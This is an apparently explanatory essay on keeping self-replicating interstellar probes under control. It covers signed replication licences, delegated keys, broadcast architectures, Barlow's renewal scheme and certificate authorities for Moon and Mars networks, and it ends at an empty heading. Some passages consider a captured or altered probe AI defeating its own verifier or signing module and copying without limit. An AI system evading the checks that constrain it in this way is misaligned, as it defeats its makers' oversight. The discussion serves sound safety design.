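# Delegating signing authority to distant probes under light-speed delay

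## Signed replication licences and the problem of distance

A self-replicating probe is an uncrewed spacecraft that flies to another star, mines material there and builds copies of itself, which fly on to further stars. Nobody has built one. The appeal is that the civilization that launches the first few probes (the origin) pays only for those, since the rest are built from material found at other stars. But because the origin doesn't supply the later copies, it has no natural control over them. A replication licence, a digitally signed statement permitting one particular new probe, would give it that control, because no probe would copy itself without one. However, a radio message takes years to travel between stars, so the origin cannot sign each licence when a probe requests it. The probes would have to carry keys that sign on the origin's behalf, and the scheme would then depend on the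 security of a key held light-years from any supervision, inside the machine whose copying it controls.

### The probes and the fear of runaway copying

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) credits Michael Arbib as the first to propose self-replicating probes in the scientific literature. In 1974, Arbib was already asking, "What if they start to mutate?"

The first engineering study, Freitas's *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (1980), came six years later. Freitas enlarged Project Daedalus, a British design for a fusion-powered craft that would fly past Barnard's star, so that it could stop at its target and reproduce. On arrival, the probe lands a 443-ton package on a moon of a gas giant. The package spends 500 years growing into a factory, which spends another 500 building and fuelling one new probe. Freitas meant to show that such a probe was plausible,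 not to provide a blueprint. Doubts about the engineering persist, as in Marinko's *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026).

To guard against copying errors, the design uses six memory stores, each holding the complete building instructions. Three stay near the factory, whose computers read two at random and consult the third where those two disagree. Robots bury the other three on the far side of the moon. A new probe receives instructions polled from at least three of the originals, so an error passes on only if the same spot goes bad in two stores. Freitas also estimated that at a mutation rate like that of genes, about one in a million, significant evolution would take a million generations, or roughly a billion years, while the probes would finish exploring the galaxy in about ten million years. This suggests that probes are unlikely to evolve new abilities in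 that time, but it is less reassuring about runaway copying, which only requires a probe to lose a restriction.

The public dispute grew out of an argument about aliens. The physicist Frank Tipler argued in 1980 that if other civilizations existed, their probes would be here by now. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) reports published estimates of 4 million to 300 million years for probes to fill the galaxy, which is far older than that. Carl Sagan and William Newman answered in 1983 that no prudent civilization would build such machines, because a mutated line might destroy its makers or reproduce without limit and turn the galaxy's matter into probes. According to Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012), though, they assumed much faster copying than Tipler had.

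Tipler had already addressed this danger in the paper they were attacking. According to Wiley, Tipler conceded that probes might mutate but argued that designers, unlike evolution, can build in restrictions so deep that any mutant is stillborn. Wiley adds that a simple checksum might be enough, and compares copying probes to cell division. Filling the galaxy takes around 100 billion acts of copying, one per star. A human body goes through some 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never have a malignant tumour. If probes copied themselves no more reliably than cells do, filling the galaxy would carry about a hundred-thousandth of one person's cancer risk. The comparison somewhat understates the risk from probes, because a body detects and destroys many of its bad cells on the spot, while a malformed probe may have no neighbour within ten light-years to destroy it.

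Gregory Benford, in the *Physics Today* letters headed *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982), thought cosmic rays and imperfect templates made mutation certain, and guessed that a wise society would keep its probes within a few hundred parsecs of home. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, argued that error correction would still work between stars but switches that cut off a central supply would not. Ellery also proposed a counter modelled on the caps of chromosomes. Before each copying, the machine physically removes one cell from a strip of blank memory cells, and the line ends when the strip runs out. Thirteen generations with two offspring each would cap the population at about 1.5 million. However, letting each machine have two offspring requires a second counter, and Ellery concedes that a fault there could set off uncontrolled copying, as in cancer.

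Runaway replication may end without intervention, but a line of probes could still do a good deal of damage near home before it died out. In *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered*, Ashworth (2022) examined recent claims that every line must fail after some number of generations and so stay small on a galactic scale.

All these built-in checks guard mainly against accidental changes. A checksum is a short number calculated from a longer piece of data, and if the data changes, the number no longer matches. It doesn't protect against someone who alters the instructions on purpose, because anyone who can calculate a checksum can replace the old one with a new one that matches. A digital signature protects against deliberate changes as well.

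### How a signed licence works

Digital signatures use a pair of keys, which are numbers generated together. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures, which anyone can check with the public key. RSA, a well-known scheme from the 1970s, can be illustrated with numbers far smaller than those used in practice. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the message 4, the signer raises it to the 7th power, getting 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, the recipient raises 16 to the 3rd power, getting 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the message.

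Anyone can check the signature, but making it requires the 7, and finding the 7 means factoring 33 into 3 × 11. This is easy for a number as small as 33 but infeasible for an ordinary computer if the number has six hundred digits. A large quantum computer could do it, so a real mission would choose a different scheme with the same two operations, signing and verifying. To sign a long message, the signer first reduces the text to a fixed-length number, called its digest, and signs that. Nobody has proved any practical scheme of this kind unbreakable, which matters more for a key that must last three thousand years than for one on a website.

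Suppose now that probe 12 wants to build a copy. A usable licence would have to carry at least the identity of the builder, an identity for the new probe (call it 12-A), and a digest of the building instructions. The origin signs the whole with its root key, whose public half every probe has carried since it was made. The verifier, the part of probe 12 that can block copying, then works through a short list:

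- The signature must match the root key's public half.
- The licence must name probe 12 as the builder.
- Probe 12 must not have built a 12-A already.
- The instructions in the copying queue must produce the digest in the licence.

If any item fails, the verifier stops the build or, in a design that checks later, keeps the finished machine switched off. (Freitas used the name Verifiers for something different, inspection robots that test the quality of ore and parts.) The names in a licence matter because a licence is data and can be copied perfectly, so a licence for "one more probe" could be reused for any number of probes.

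Delegation adds a second kind of signed statement, the certificate. Probe 12 has its own key pair and keeps the private key in a signing module, which is protected hardware that stores the key and signs with it. The certificate is signed with the root key. It states that the public key belongs to probe 12 and that licences signed with the matching private key are valid, which makes that private key a delegated key. When probe 12 signs the licence for 12-A, the verifier checks the licence against probe 12's public key, then the certificate against the root key.

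If probe 12 may also certify the key of its offspring, 12-A, then 12-A can license copies too. A probe ten generations down would present its licence with a chain of ten certificates, each signed by the key one step nearer the root. The verifier can check the whole chain without contacting home. Certificates can also carry restrictions, such as a cap on further levels of delegation, as some web certificates do.

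Under this arrangement, probe 12 authorises its own replication. The licence adds control only if the signing module is harder to corrupt than the rest of the probe, or if it stops signing at a limit that the rest of the probe cannot change. Most of the difficulty in delegation is in meeting these conditions.

### The reference mission

In the reference mission, each hop covers 10 light-years at a tenth of the speed of light, which takes 100 years. The probe then spends 50 years building two copies, which leave for the next stars. At hop n, the probe is up to 10n light-years from the origin. If the route runs straight outward, a question takes 10n years to get home and the answer takes another 10n to come back, a wait of 20n years. The wait is shorter if the route bends, because the probe is closer to home. The table follows the descendants of one launched probe, assuming that none of them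 stops to wait.

| Hop | Light-years from origin | Year of arrival | Probes arriving | Wait for an answer, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 250 | 2 | 40 |
| 5 | 50 | 700 | 16 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,450 | 512 | 200 |
| 20 | 200 | 2,950 | 524,288 | 400 |

From hop 3 onward, a probe waits longer for an answer than it takes to build a copy. From hop 8 onward, it waits longer than it takes to build a copy and fly a whole hop, and these delays add up along the line. Benford's neighbourhood of a few hundred parsecs would have the same problem, because it extends to roughly a thousand light-years, where a question and its answer take two thousand years.

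How much this delay matters depends on the building time, and 50 years is quick. With the thousand-year building programme in Freitas's design, a probe as far out as hop 50 that asked for a licence on landing would have its answer by the time the new probe was ready. Shorter hops would also help. *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022), an editorial on the Sagan and Tipler debate, puts the nearest star at 5 light-years on average, which would halve the wait at each hop. The need for delegated keys therefore falls on origins that want fast expansion, which also have the most to fear from runaway replication.

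### What can go wrong with a delegated key

Putting a signing key aboard a probe opens two routes to unlicensed copies that a key kept at home does not.

Someone may copy the private key out of the signing module. Any machine that holds the key can then sign any number of licences, and a count kept inside the original module cannot limit them. The key can also travel by radio, ten times faster than the probes, so a key stolen at one star can reach others well before the next generation of probes does.

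The key can also stay in its module and sign what it should not. If the probe's computer submits a false request, or the module miscounts the licences it has issued, the resulting licence still passes every check. This is usually less harmful than theft of the key, because the damage is limited to one piece of hardware, which signs only as fast as it can, stops when it breaks, and may still enforce a quota on licences. The exception is a module that can certify other keys. If an attacker gets it to sign one certificate for a key the attacker generated, the attacker can use that key outside the module, which is nearly as bad as theft. Only the restrictions written into the certificates above that key still hold.

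A probe that can copy itself may also bypass the licence check by building a copy with no working verifier. No arrangement of keys prevents this, so every licence scheme has this limit, whether or not it delegates signing authority.

The likelihood of each failure depends on whether the probe is mutated or captured. A mutated probe is one whose hardware, software or copied instructions have changed through undirected error. A captured probe is one that an intelligent party directs towards making unlicensed copies. That party may be an outsider or the probe's own control system after some alteration. A captured probe searches for weaknesses that a mutated probe would meet only by chance. Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* makes much the same distinction between "autonomous runaway" and "hijackability".

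In the common signature schemes, a random string passes as a valid signature less than once in 10³⁸ tries, and Wiley's galaxy needs only about 10¹¹ copies. A mutation is much more likely to make a signing module approve every request, or to reset its count, than to forge a signature. Redundancy deals well with such faults. In the comments under the Centauri Dreams article, one reader calculated that five independent checks, each allowed to fail one time in a hundred, would all fail together only once in 10 billion generations. Another doubted that checks running inside a machine could ever be fully independent of it. Both readers have a point. Multiplying the failure rates is sound for cosmic rays striking separate parts, but worthless against an attacker who understands the design, because whatever defeats one check may defeat all five. An attacker who captures a probe also has its factory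 and centuries in which to try again.

The two cases can also occur together, if an error in the control system produces a machine that aims to make more copies and is intelligent enough to plan for them. Wiley expected advanced probes to be at least as intelligent as people and found this reassuring, since such a probe would notice when one of its offspring was badly abnormal. But a probe that intelligent, once altered, would be about the most capable attacker its own signing module could face. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, accepts that the probe needs a sufficiently capable AI to work at all and that the designers must constrain that AI from doing harm.

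There appears to be no complete published design for licensing probes in this way. Writers on probes have proposed checksums, error correction, counters and distance as safeguards, and *The prospect of von Neumann probes* calls for several layers of protection that "have yet to be explored". But the separate parts of a licence scheme exist on Earth, some in daily use and some as detailed proposals. Companies that issue web certificates delegate signing authority through chains of keys. Manufacturers sell devices containing secret keys to customers who try to extract them. Nuclear states have had to decide what a commander who loses contact with the capital may do alone.

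Signing systems on Earth have a record of real attacks and mistakes, which speculation about probes lacks. But when a key on Earth is compromised, its owners can often revoke it within days and send someone to inspect the hardware. A success that depended on such help is therefore weak evidence about a probe a hundred light-years away, though a failure that happened despite it is stronger evidence.

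## Replicators that need a signal from home for each copy

The simplest way to keep a signing key out of a probe is to make every decision at home and require a signal from there for each copy. Engineers developed such schemes between the 1980s and 2006, mostly for molecular machines in laboratories. In the original version, the signal carried the building instructions, so a machine cut off from it had neither the permission nor the instructions to copy itself.

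### Building instructions sent by broadcast

Most designs for self-replicating machines store a complete set of plans inside the machine, as living things do, but Freitas and Merkle point out that this isn't logically necessary. In what they call the broadcast architecture, one computer holds the plans and transmits instructions to many constructors, which have the arms and tools and carry out each step as it arrives. Only the constructors multiply, not the computer. Freitas and Merkle describe an early design by Merkle in which the constructors can barely interpret a command to move an arm one nanometre to the left. They receive commands as sound and get their energy from a chemical fuel. Living cells have a similar division of labour. The nucleus holds the DNA and sends out messenger molecules, which up to ten million ribosomes follow to build proteins.

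Constructors of this kind are small, and the operator can switch them to a new product by changing the signal. They also cannot work alone, so Freitas and Merkle class them as "inherently safe", meaning that their design leaves them unable to survive mutation or to evolve, and that they don't compete with living things for resources. Freitas and Merkle want the law to prohibit any artificial replicator that doesn't meet these conditions.

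This protection differs in kind from a licence, because a constructor that has lost its signal lacks the plans for a copy and has no verifier that anyone could disable. A licensed probe already has everything it needs to make a copy, and only its verifier prevents it. Withholding the plans is about as strong as a safeguard against mutation can be, since random damage will not produce a set of building plans.

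Most of that strength disappears between stars. Workers on Earth could have operated the lunar factory that a NASA study proposed in 1980, because a command to the Moon and its result take under three seconds. In the reference mission, a 50-year build allows two such exchanges at the first hop and none from hop 3 onward. The origin could transmit the whole sequence without waiting for results, but that suits identical machines in a tank of prepared chemicals, whereas a probe on an unsurveyed moon must work out for itself where to dig. The probe would need to carry much of the planning computer, but Freitas and Merkle's claim of safety is clearest when people control that computer directly.

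A captured probe can also record the instructions it receives. Once it has a full set, it can reuse them for every later copy, so by withholding the plans the origin can firmly veto the first copy but has very little control over later ones.

### The Foresight Guidelines

In February 1999 the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit, held a workshop in Monterey, California, to draft safety rules for molecular machines. Merkle took part. Version 3.7 of the resulting Guidelines, from 2000, lists several built-in safeguards, including dependence on broadcast transmissions, termination dates and a need for an artificial "vitamin" that doesn't occur in nature. The Guidelines also recommend that a device carrying its own blueprint encrypt it, so that any copying error randomises the blueprint, and that replicating systems generate audit trails.

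The encryption rule keeps the blueprint scrambled, so that only a machine with the right key can read it. In a suitable cipher, every part of the readable text depends on every part of the scrambled text. If a cosmic ray flips one bit of the stored blueprint, decryption yields noise and the factory cannot build the mutant, which is the outcome Tipler wanted. In some common cipher modes, however, a flipped bit damages only the matching bit of the readable text, which would let the mutation through. Encryption also protects only against errors in the stored blueprint. It would not catch a fault in the verifier's circuits or a mistake made after decryption.

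The physicist Freeman Dyson thought encryption as a defence against hijacking was the most interesting idea in the Guidelines, and wondered whether cells had evolved anything like it against viruses. Encryption is a weak defence for a captured probe, because the probe needs the key to build from its blueprint. Whoever controls the probe can therefore decrypt the blueprint, delete the verifier from the design and encrypt the result again. A signature on the blueprint is harder to get around, since the captor can't forge one and would have to disable the signature check.

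Audit trails, running records of what a system has copied, look more promising, though a captor that orders an unlicensed copy can also falsify the record. If the record is accurate, the origin would hear of an unlicensed copy built at hop 5 when that copy was only halfway to its next star, because a radio report travels ten times faster than the probes.

*Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006, sixth version) includes the principle that "artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". A self-replicating star probe breaks that rule because it has to copy itself in such an environment. The Guidelines' safeguards assume that the machine is in a laboratory and that people can intervene. The document recommends combining two of these safeguards by sending encrypted instructions to a machine with no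 instruction set of its own. Even there, it concedes, a sophisticated and determined adversary can get around most embedded controls, and it suggests that defenders may need an active "immune system" to find and deactivate rogue machines.

Replicators can depend on a controlled supply of materials instead of a signal. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben designed two such kill switches for replicators on the Moon. The Moon has little sodium or chlorine, so Earth would ship salt, which the machines would need to make some of their magnets, glass and silicones. A depot at the lunar south pole would supply tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium. Cutting off either supply would stop replication. They warn that the depots would become bottlenecks as the population grew, and that the salt switch would not work on Mars.

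The reference mission shows why Ellery ruled out such switches for interstellar probes. A shipment to hop 10 takes a thousand years at probe speed, and the number of destinations doubles with each generation. In 2025 Ellery still relied on safeguards each probe carries, error correction and a cap on generations.

A licence avoids the shipping problem because it weighs nothing and travels at the speed of light. But a probe can copy a licence at will, unlike a kilogram of salt, which it can't duplicate without finding more.

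### Waiting for an answer

Gohd (2026), in *1 light-day from Earth! NASA's Voyager 1 probe hits huge milestone*, reported in November that signals now take 24 hours to reach Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, so a question and its answer take two days. According to NASA, the spacecraft took just over 49 years to get that far. The first star of the reference mission is about 3,650 times as distant.

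Suppose each probe finishes a copy, reports it, and keeps it switched off until a licence arrives. The wait at hop n is 20n years, so the waits over N hops add up to 20 × (1 + 2 + … + N) = 10N(N + 1) years. Travel and building take 150N years. The two totals are equal at N = 14, where waiting doubles the length of the mission. Beyond that, waiting takes longer than travel and building, because it grows with the square of the distance.

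A probe can shorten the wait by requesting the licence before the copy is ready. If it sends the request on landing, the 50 years of building overlap with the exchange of messages, and the probe loses no time at the first two hops. It can also send the request as it leaves the previous star. The request then travels 10(n − 1) light-years home and the answer travels 10n light-years out, so the licence arrives 20n − 10 years after departure. Because the copy is ready 150 years after departure, the probe doesn't have to wait through hop 8.

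| Hops completed | Travel and building, in years | Total wait, asking when the copy is finished | Total wait, asking on landing | Total wait, asking on departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,200 | 720 | 360 | 0 |
| 14 | 2,100 | 2,100 | 1,440 | 420 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 101,000 | 96,040 | 85,560 |

At hop 100, even the earliest of these requests shortens the wait by only 15 per cent. To eliminate the wait for a copy finished at hop 100, an ancestor would have to send the request from hop 87, on behalf of 8,192 copies that its descendants had yet to build.

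Asking early also provides less information. A probe that waits until its copy is finished can send home a full inspection report. That report is 20n years old when the licence arrives, but little about the copy should have changed if it has stayed switched off. A request sent at departure can describe only the builder, because the copy will not exist for another 150 years.

Waiting takes up a much smaller share of the mission when probes are slow. Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, proposed probes that fly at a hundredth of the speed of light, make hops of up to 100 light-years, and take 1,000 years to reproduce. If every hop covered the full 100 light-years and every copy waited for an answer, total waiting time would not match total travel and building time until hop 109, nearly 11,000 light-years from home. In the reference mission, it does so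 at 140 light-years.

Barlow's scheme is the closest published proposal to a licence from home, but it grants a general permission that lapses unless renewed, instead of approving each copy. Each colony of machines takes instructions from its parent colony, and the chain leads back to Earth. Every 100 years the innermost colonies ask Earth "Shall we continue?" After 1,000 years without a yes, they send an order down the chain to build no more probes. The automatic factories in Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac", which Freitas and Merkle quote, have the opposite default and go on consuming a ruined Earth because their owners have no way to tell them that the war is over.

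A grace period of a thousand years is reasonable for Barlow's probes, which need 11,000 years to make one full hop and finish the building that follows. In the reference mission, it would allow six more generations, increasing the number of probes 64-fold. Barlow also doesn't explain how a colony would tell a genuine instruction from a forged one, and notes that allowing updates by radio would expose the colonies to computer viruses. Signatures would let a colony reject forged instructions, but they wouldn't prevent it from ignoring genuine ones.

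### Signing before the probe arrives

The origin has the flight plan, so it can sign a licence before the probe requests one and time the transmission to reach the star when the probe does. If the star is at distance D and the probe flies at speed v, the probe arrives D/v after launch. The licence travels at the speed of light, c, and takes D/c, so the origin must send it D/v − D/c after launch. For the first hop, that is year 90 of a 100-year flight.

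The newest report available at that moment is already old. A report that the probe sends at time t comes from a distance vt and reaches home at t + vt/c. Setting this equal to the time when the licence must leave gives

t = (D/v) × (1 − v/c) / (1 + v/c),

or 81.8 years for the first hop. The age of the news when the licence arrives is the difference between D/v and t:

age = 2D / (c(1 + v/c)).

With D at 10 light-years and v at a tenth of c, this comes to 18.2 years. Operators at the origin have seen the first 81.8 years of the flight and must guess the rest, as well as the landing and everything the probe does afterwards.

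The same timing is possible at every later star, but the news gets about 18 or 19 years older with each hop. For a probe landing at hop 5, the latest report is 91 years old, and the probe sent it in flight. At hop 6 the news is 110 years old and predates the probe's departure, so the origin signs without having heard that the probe left the star where it was made. At hop 10 the latest report is 186 years old and comes from the probe's parent, which was then on its way to hop 9.

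The origin must therefore approve copies without current information about the probes, but its approval still has some value because it can be withheld. Some of the best reasons to stop would arise at home, where the origin would learn of them without a long delay. If engineers there found a flaw in the design, or a mathematician broke the signature scheme, the origin could stop sending licences the same day. It could also respond to trouble further out, but only long after the trouble began.

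Signing ahead adds no waiting time, but the origin has to keep transmitting throughout the expansion, which takes nearly three thousand years for 20 hops. If the civilization there collapses or loses interest, copying stops. Some civilizations would see that as a safeguard and others as the loss of the mission.

### Carrying licences signed in advance

The origin could instead sign every licence before launch and store them all in the first probe, which would pass a share to each copy. The first probe might then have to carry hundreds of billions of licences. Ellery estimates that 24 generations, with two offspring each, would produce 424 billion machines, enough for the galaxy, but the formula printed beside the estimate, 3²⁴, gives only 282 billion. The larger figure comes from a formula in Ellery and Eiben, which sums 3 + 3² + … + 3²⁴ and seems to count surviving parents again in each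 generation. The larger figure is the harder test of this scheme, and it is close to Barlow's figure of about 400 billion stars in the galaxy.

NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* specifies a suitable signature scheme, ML-DSA. Signatures in its smallest version, ML-DSA-44, are 2,420 bytes long. At that size, 424 billion signatures take up about one petabyte (a million gigabytes), which fits on a shelf of present-day drives. The names and digests in the licences would add a little more. If each copy takes half of its parent's stock, each copy's share falls to about one gigabyte after twenty generations.

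Storage is therefore no obstacle for probes that can manufacture modern memory. (It would be one for the lunar machines that Ellery describes, which could keep their programs in woven wire at 2.5 million bits per cubic metre. A petabyte in that form would fill more than three cubic kilometres.)

The main difficulty is that the licences must name machines that don't yet exist. The origin could instead sign 424 billion licences that each permit one copy without naming the machines, but these could be reused. A verifier can keep a list of the licences it has accepted to prevent reuse within one probe. The list can't stop two sister probes 10 or 20 light-years apart from each using the same licence, because each would need at least a decade to learn what the other had done.

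Numbering the probes in advance helps only a little. A licence might permit probe 12 to build 12-A, but a captured probe could load the identity "12" into several machines, and each would qualify. To prove it is the real probe 12, a machine needs a private key that no other machine has, and the licence must contain the matching public key. NIST likewise says that, for signatures in general, binding a public key to an identity requires proof that the holder has the private key.

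For a descendant that doesn't exist yet, the origin would have to generate the key pair before launch and send the private key along. This again takes little space, since an ML-DSA private key can be regenerated from a 32-byte seed, and 424 billion seeds would occupy about 14 terabytes. But each descendant's seed travels inside its ancestors, so whoever captures the first probe obtains the private keys of the entire family and can impersonate any member centuries before it is due to be built. Encrypting the seeds doesn't solve this, because something aboard must hold the key that unlocks them at the right time.

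Alternatively, each new probe can generate its own key pair when it is built, so that no ancestor ever holds its private key. The origin then can't have signed the public key in advance, so another signer has to sign it on the spot with a delegated key.

The origin would also have to guess how the probes' family tree will branch. Barlow counts about 15,000 stars within 100 light-years of Earth. At the same density, there are about 120,000 within 200 light-years, far fewer than the 524,288 probes that would arrive at hop 20 if the doubling in the reference mission never slowed. Many branches must therefore end early, and nobody can tell at launch which ones. If the origin signs for all of them, unused licences will accumulate aboard the probes, where a captor could find them.

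If a thief copies the whole stock of licences signed in advance, their finite number limits the damage, as long as verifiers elsewhere are intact and notice reuse. A stolen delegated key, by contrast, can sign an unlimited number of licences. Signing keys that work only a fixed number of times are meant to impose the same limit without requiring every copy to be named at launch. Advance licences also tie each copy to building instructions that the origin approved before launch, which blocks both harmful changes and useful corrections.

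### What each method costs

| Method | What it costs | What the origin knows when it approves |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for an answer | 20n years at hop n, less if the probe asks early; up to 101,000 years over 100 hops | The condition of the finished copy, 10n years ago |
| Signing ahead | No waiting, but transmissions for as long as the expansion lasts | How the builder was doing in flight; from hop 6, nothing since before it departed |
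| Carrying licences | No waiting or transmissions, but licences that work twice or private keys that travel with ancestors | The design of the probes, and nothing that happens after launch |
| Delegating a key | No waiting or transmissions, but a signing key within a captor's reach | Which key it is trusting and under what restrictions, but nothing about the copy |

Delegation gives the origin no more knowledge of a particular copy than carried licences do, but it moves the decision to where the information is. A signing module on the probe can require a same-day inspection of the finished copy and refuse to sign if the result is bad, which no signer at home can do. In a captured probe it might not refuse, because the captor may control the instruments used for the inspection.

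An origin could also change methods along the way. Requests sent at departure add no delay through hop 8, so the first 255 probes descended from each launch, counting the launched probe itself, could rely entirely on licences signed at home. Delegated keys, or a licensing authority stationed closer than home, would be needed only from hop 9. Within 80 light-years of the origin, only probes bound for more distant stars would then carry signing keys, but every licence in that region would be based on a report that was 150 years old by the time the copy was finished.

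## Certificate authorities for the Moon and Mars

Space agencies already face a mild form of the probes' problem. Light takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, and every 26 months the Sun blocks the path for two weeks. A spacecraft at Mars that receives a signed command needs to know whether the signer's key is genuine, but the body that can confirm this is on Earth. On the internet, that body is a certificate authority, which signs certificates tying public keys to their owners, much as the origin would for its probes. Engineers have begun to design and simulate ways to move part of this job off Earth.

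### Messages that wait for a link

Internet protocols assume that both ends of a conversation are online at the same time. Delay-tolerant networking, designed for deep space, drops that assumption. A spacecraft packs its message into a bundle and sends it to a relay, which stores the bundle and forwards it when the next link opens. *Key Establishment in the Space Environment* (Dowling, Hale and colleagues, 2025) explains that the standard security layer for these bundles relies by default on pre-shared keys, which are secret numbers that operators distribute in advance to every machine that must process the message, including relays. *Towards Minimal Certificates for Federated Space Public Key Infrastructure* (Roşu and Graur) says that space standards in general still rely mainly on shared secrets.

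Shared secret keys would not secure replication licences. The same key both makes and checks the proof of origin, so any machine that can verify a message can also forge one. Anyone who captured one probe could extract its key and write licences for every probe that shares it. Digital signatures avoid this because the verifier holds only the public key.

Even for ordinary missions, Dowling and colleagues object to a fixed shared key, because one theft exposes every past and future message it protects. They recommend continuous key agreement, in which spacecraft set up a shared secret once and keep refreshing it, without a new round trip each time they reconnect. Refreshing can lock out a thief who copied a key and left, but not a captor who stays aboard a probe and sees each new key as it appears. Spacecraft also need a way to learn which public key belongs to whom, and for that Dowling and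 colleagues point to other systems.

### Confirming keys near Mars

One of those systems is KeySpace, a test framework from the University of Oxford. In *KEYSPACE*, Smailes, Birnbach and colleagues (2024) simulated 66 satellites and 256 ground stations at Earth, 8 satellites and 12 ground stations at the Moon, and 66 satellites and 12 ground stations at Mars. Relay satellites connect the three groups. The researchers deliberately included too few relays for constant contact, to see how the system handles interruptions.

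The attacker in this model has one legitimate user's private key and controls at least one machine in the network, perhaps a hijacked satellite. The attacker tries to send forged measurements or commands, signed with that key, to as many machines as possible for as long as possible. To guard against this, a station that receives a signed message checks whether the sender's certificate is still valid. It can use the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), querying an authority and waiting for a signed reply.

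Smailes and colleagues compared a single certificate authority on Earth with a distributed system that adds a local authority in each segment of the network. Checking certificate status with OCSP added an average of 115.8 seconds to a first message under the central system and 4.85 seconds under the distributed one. Sending the status check alongside the message instead of after it reduced the delay to about 2 seconds.

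The first average understates how poorly the central arrangement works for Mars, because the simulation covers every pair of ground stations, and in more than four-fifths of those pairs both stations are on Earth. In a separate test of an Earth-only network, the check added 5.8 seconds. If it added about the same delay for the Earth pairs in the larger network, it must have added about 11 minutes on average for the remaining pairs. Smailes and colleagues call the central arrangement infeasible, although in their results every message eventually arrived.

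The local authorities confirm certificates, but only the central authority can issue, update or cancel them. Whenever it does, it sends a signed notice to each local authority, which uses the notices to answer queries. A new station on Mars would still need a signature from Earth before any other station trusted its key. The simulation doesn't measure that wait, because every station starts with a certificate.

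This division works well in a communications network, where an authority issues a certificate once and other stations may check it thousands of times, so moving the checks to Mars removes most of the waiting. But a replication licence may need only one check, which the builder's own verifier can do locally. The probe's long wait is for the licence to be signed, which in KeySpace still happens on Earth.

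The simulation also doesn't cover the capture of an authority. Its attacker can jam the links around an authority but never holds an authority's key, whereas someone who captured a licensing probe would have its key from the start. Light speed sets the longest it can take to cancel a stolen key, which was about 24 minutes in the simulation without jamming and would be at least a century at hop 10.

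### Authorities in orbit

*Toward Space-Based Public Key Systems* (Yasmin, Esteves-Verissimo and Shoker, May 2026) reports that no certificate authority or validation service yet operates in space. It mainly covers satellites near Earth, for which limited visibility from the ground is a bigger obstacle than distance. A satellite may wait up to 24 hours to pass over the same ground station again. It can query the ground through a relay satellite in about half a second, but a service in medium orbit could answer a satellite in low orbit in about 60 milliseconds.

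Yasmin and colleagues propose two designs. In the more cautious one, authorities on the ground issue every certificate and satellites in orbit only validate them. In the other, which they call "fully autonomous", an authority in orbit also issues, renews and cancels certificates. But each applicant must first register on the ground, where an authority checks its name and organisation and gives it an initial certificate. The satellite then presents this certificate in orbit to receive a new one. This design therefore still depends on people or institutions on Earth to establish who the applicant is.

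The space agencies' own joint project is more conservative and keeps every authority on the ground. The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), through which agencies agree on data standards, has specified an Intergovernmental Certification Authority with three parts. A root authority anchors the system. A bridge authority and each agency's own authority sign certificates for one another, so that one agency's spacecraft can trust another's. An issuing authority serves small agencies and projects that have no authority of their own. Yasmin and colleagues note that the specification doesn't cover how a spacecraft in orbit would check a certificate.

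The project is also at an early stage. In an email to colleagues at NASA and CCSDS, Shames (2024) described the draft as a reference architecture that engineers could not implement directly, meant for trials on the ground and for exploring "what might work in space". In the same exchange, Howard Weiss, who worked on the draft, said the group had switched to a faster, experimental track because there was "little momentum" from other agencies. According to CCSDS's *Results of CMC Polls Closing 13 December 2024* (2024), seven of the eleven members voted on publication, all in favour.

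### From confirming to issuing

These systems and proposals delegate very different amounts of power, though they often use the word "authority" for all of it. The table lists them from least power delegated to most.

| Power delegated | Example | What a captor could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on the root's signed statements | A sender that attaches a recent status reply to its message | Withhold or delay statements, but not change them |
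| Confirming that a certificate is valid | Local authorities in the simulation by Smailes and colleagues; validators in the cautious design by Yasmin and colleagues | Keep a cancelled certificate in use, or reject a good one |
| Issuing to known parties | The orbital authority in the other design by Yasmin and colleagues | Certify impostors, if nobody checks the applicant's first certificate |
| Creating new issuers | An orbital root authority with subordinates, which Yasmin and colleagues suggest briefly | Certify a key of its own and issue from it anywhere |

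What an attacker gains by capturing a validator also depends on how much the satellites check for themselves. In the cautious design, a satellite sends a certificate to the validator, which checks the whole chain of signatures and returns a signed verdict. If the satellite relies on that verdict alone, a captured validator can approve a certificate that no authority signed. A satellite avoids this forgery if it verifies the chain itself and asks the validator only whether the certificate has been revoked.

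The design that issues certificates in orbit has a similar gap. The orbital authority is supposed to serve only applicants that already have a certificate from the ground, but the satellites that later rely on its certificates check only the chain that runs through the orbital authority. An attacker who captured the authority could therefore issue certificates to applicants without a ground certificate, and the satellites would accept them. To prevent this, satellites would have to demand both certificates.

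Replication licensing requires the greatest of these powers for most of an expansion. If the origin signs a licence before launch, or transmits it ahead of a probe's arrival, the probe only has to pass on the root's statements. But once probe 12 licenses 12-A itself, it issues a licence to a machine that did not exist at launch and that nobody at home has identified. If 12-A is to license copies of its own, probe 12 must also make it an issuer.

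Not every probe needs this power if the expansion has a planned end. If the reference mission stops at hop 20, the 524,288 probes at that hop build nothing and need no signing key. The 262,144 at hop 19 must license copies but don't need to create issuers. Only the 262,143 at earlier hops, a quarter of the total, need the power to create issuers. An origin could reduce the risk by giving each generation only the power it will use, but the early probes, whose capture would affect the most descendants, would still have full power.

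### From light-minutes to light-years

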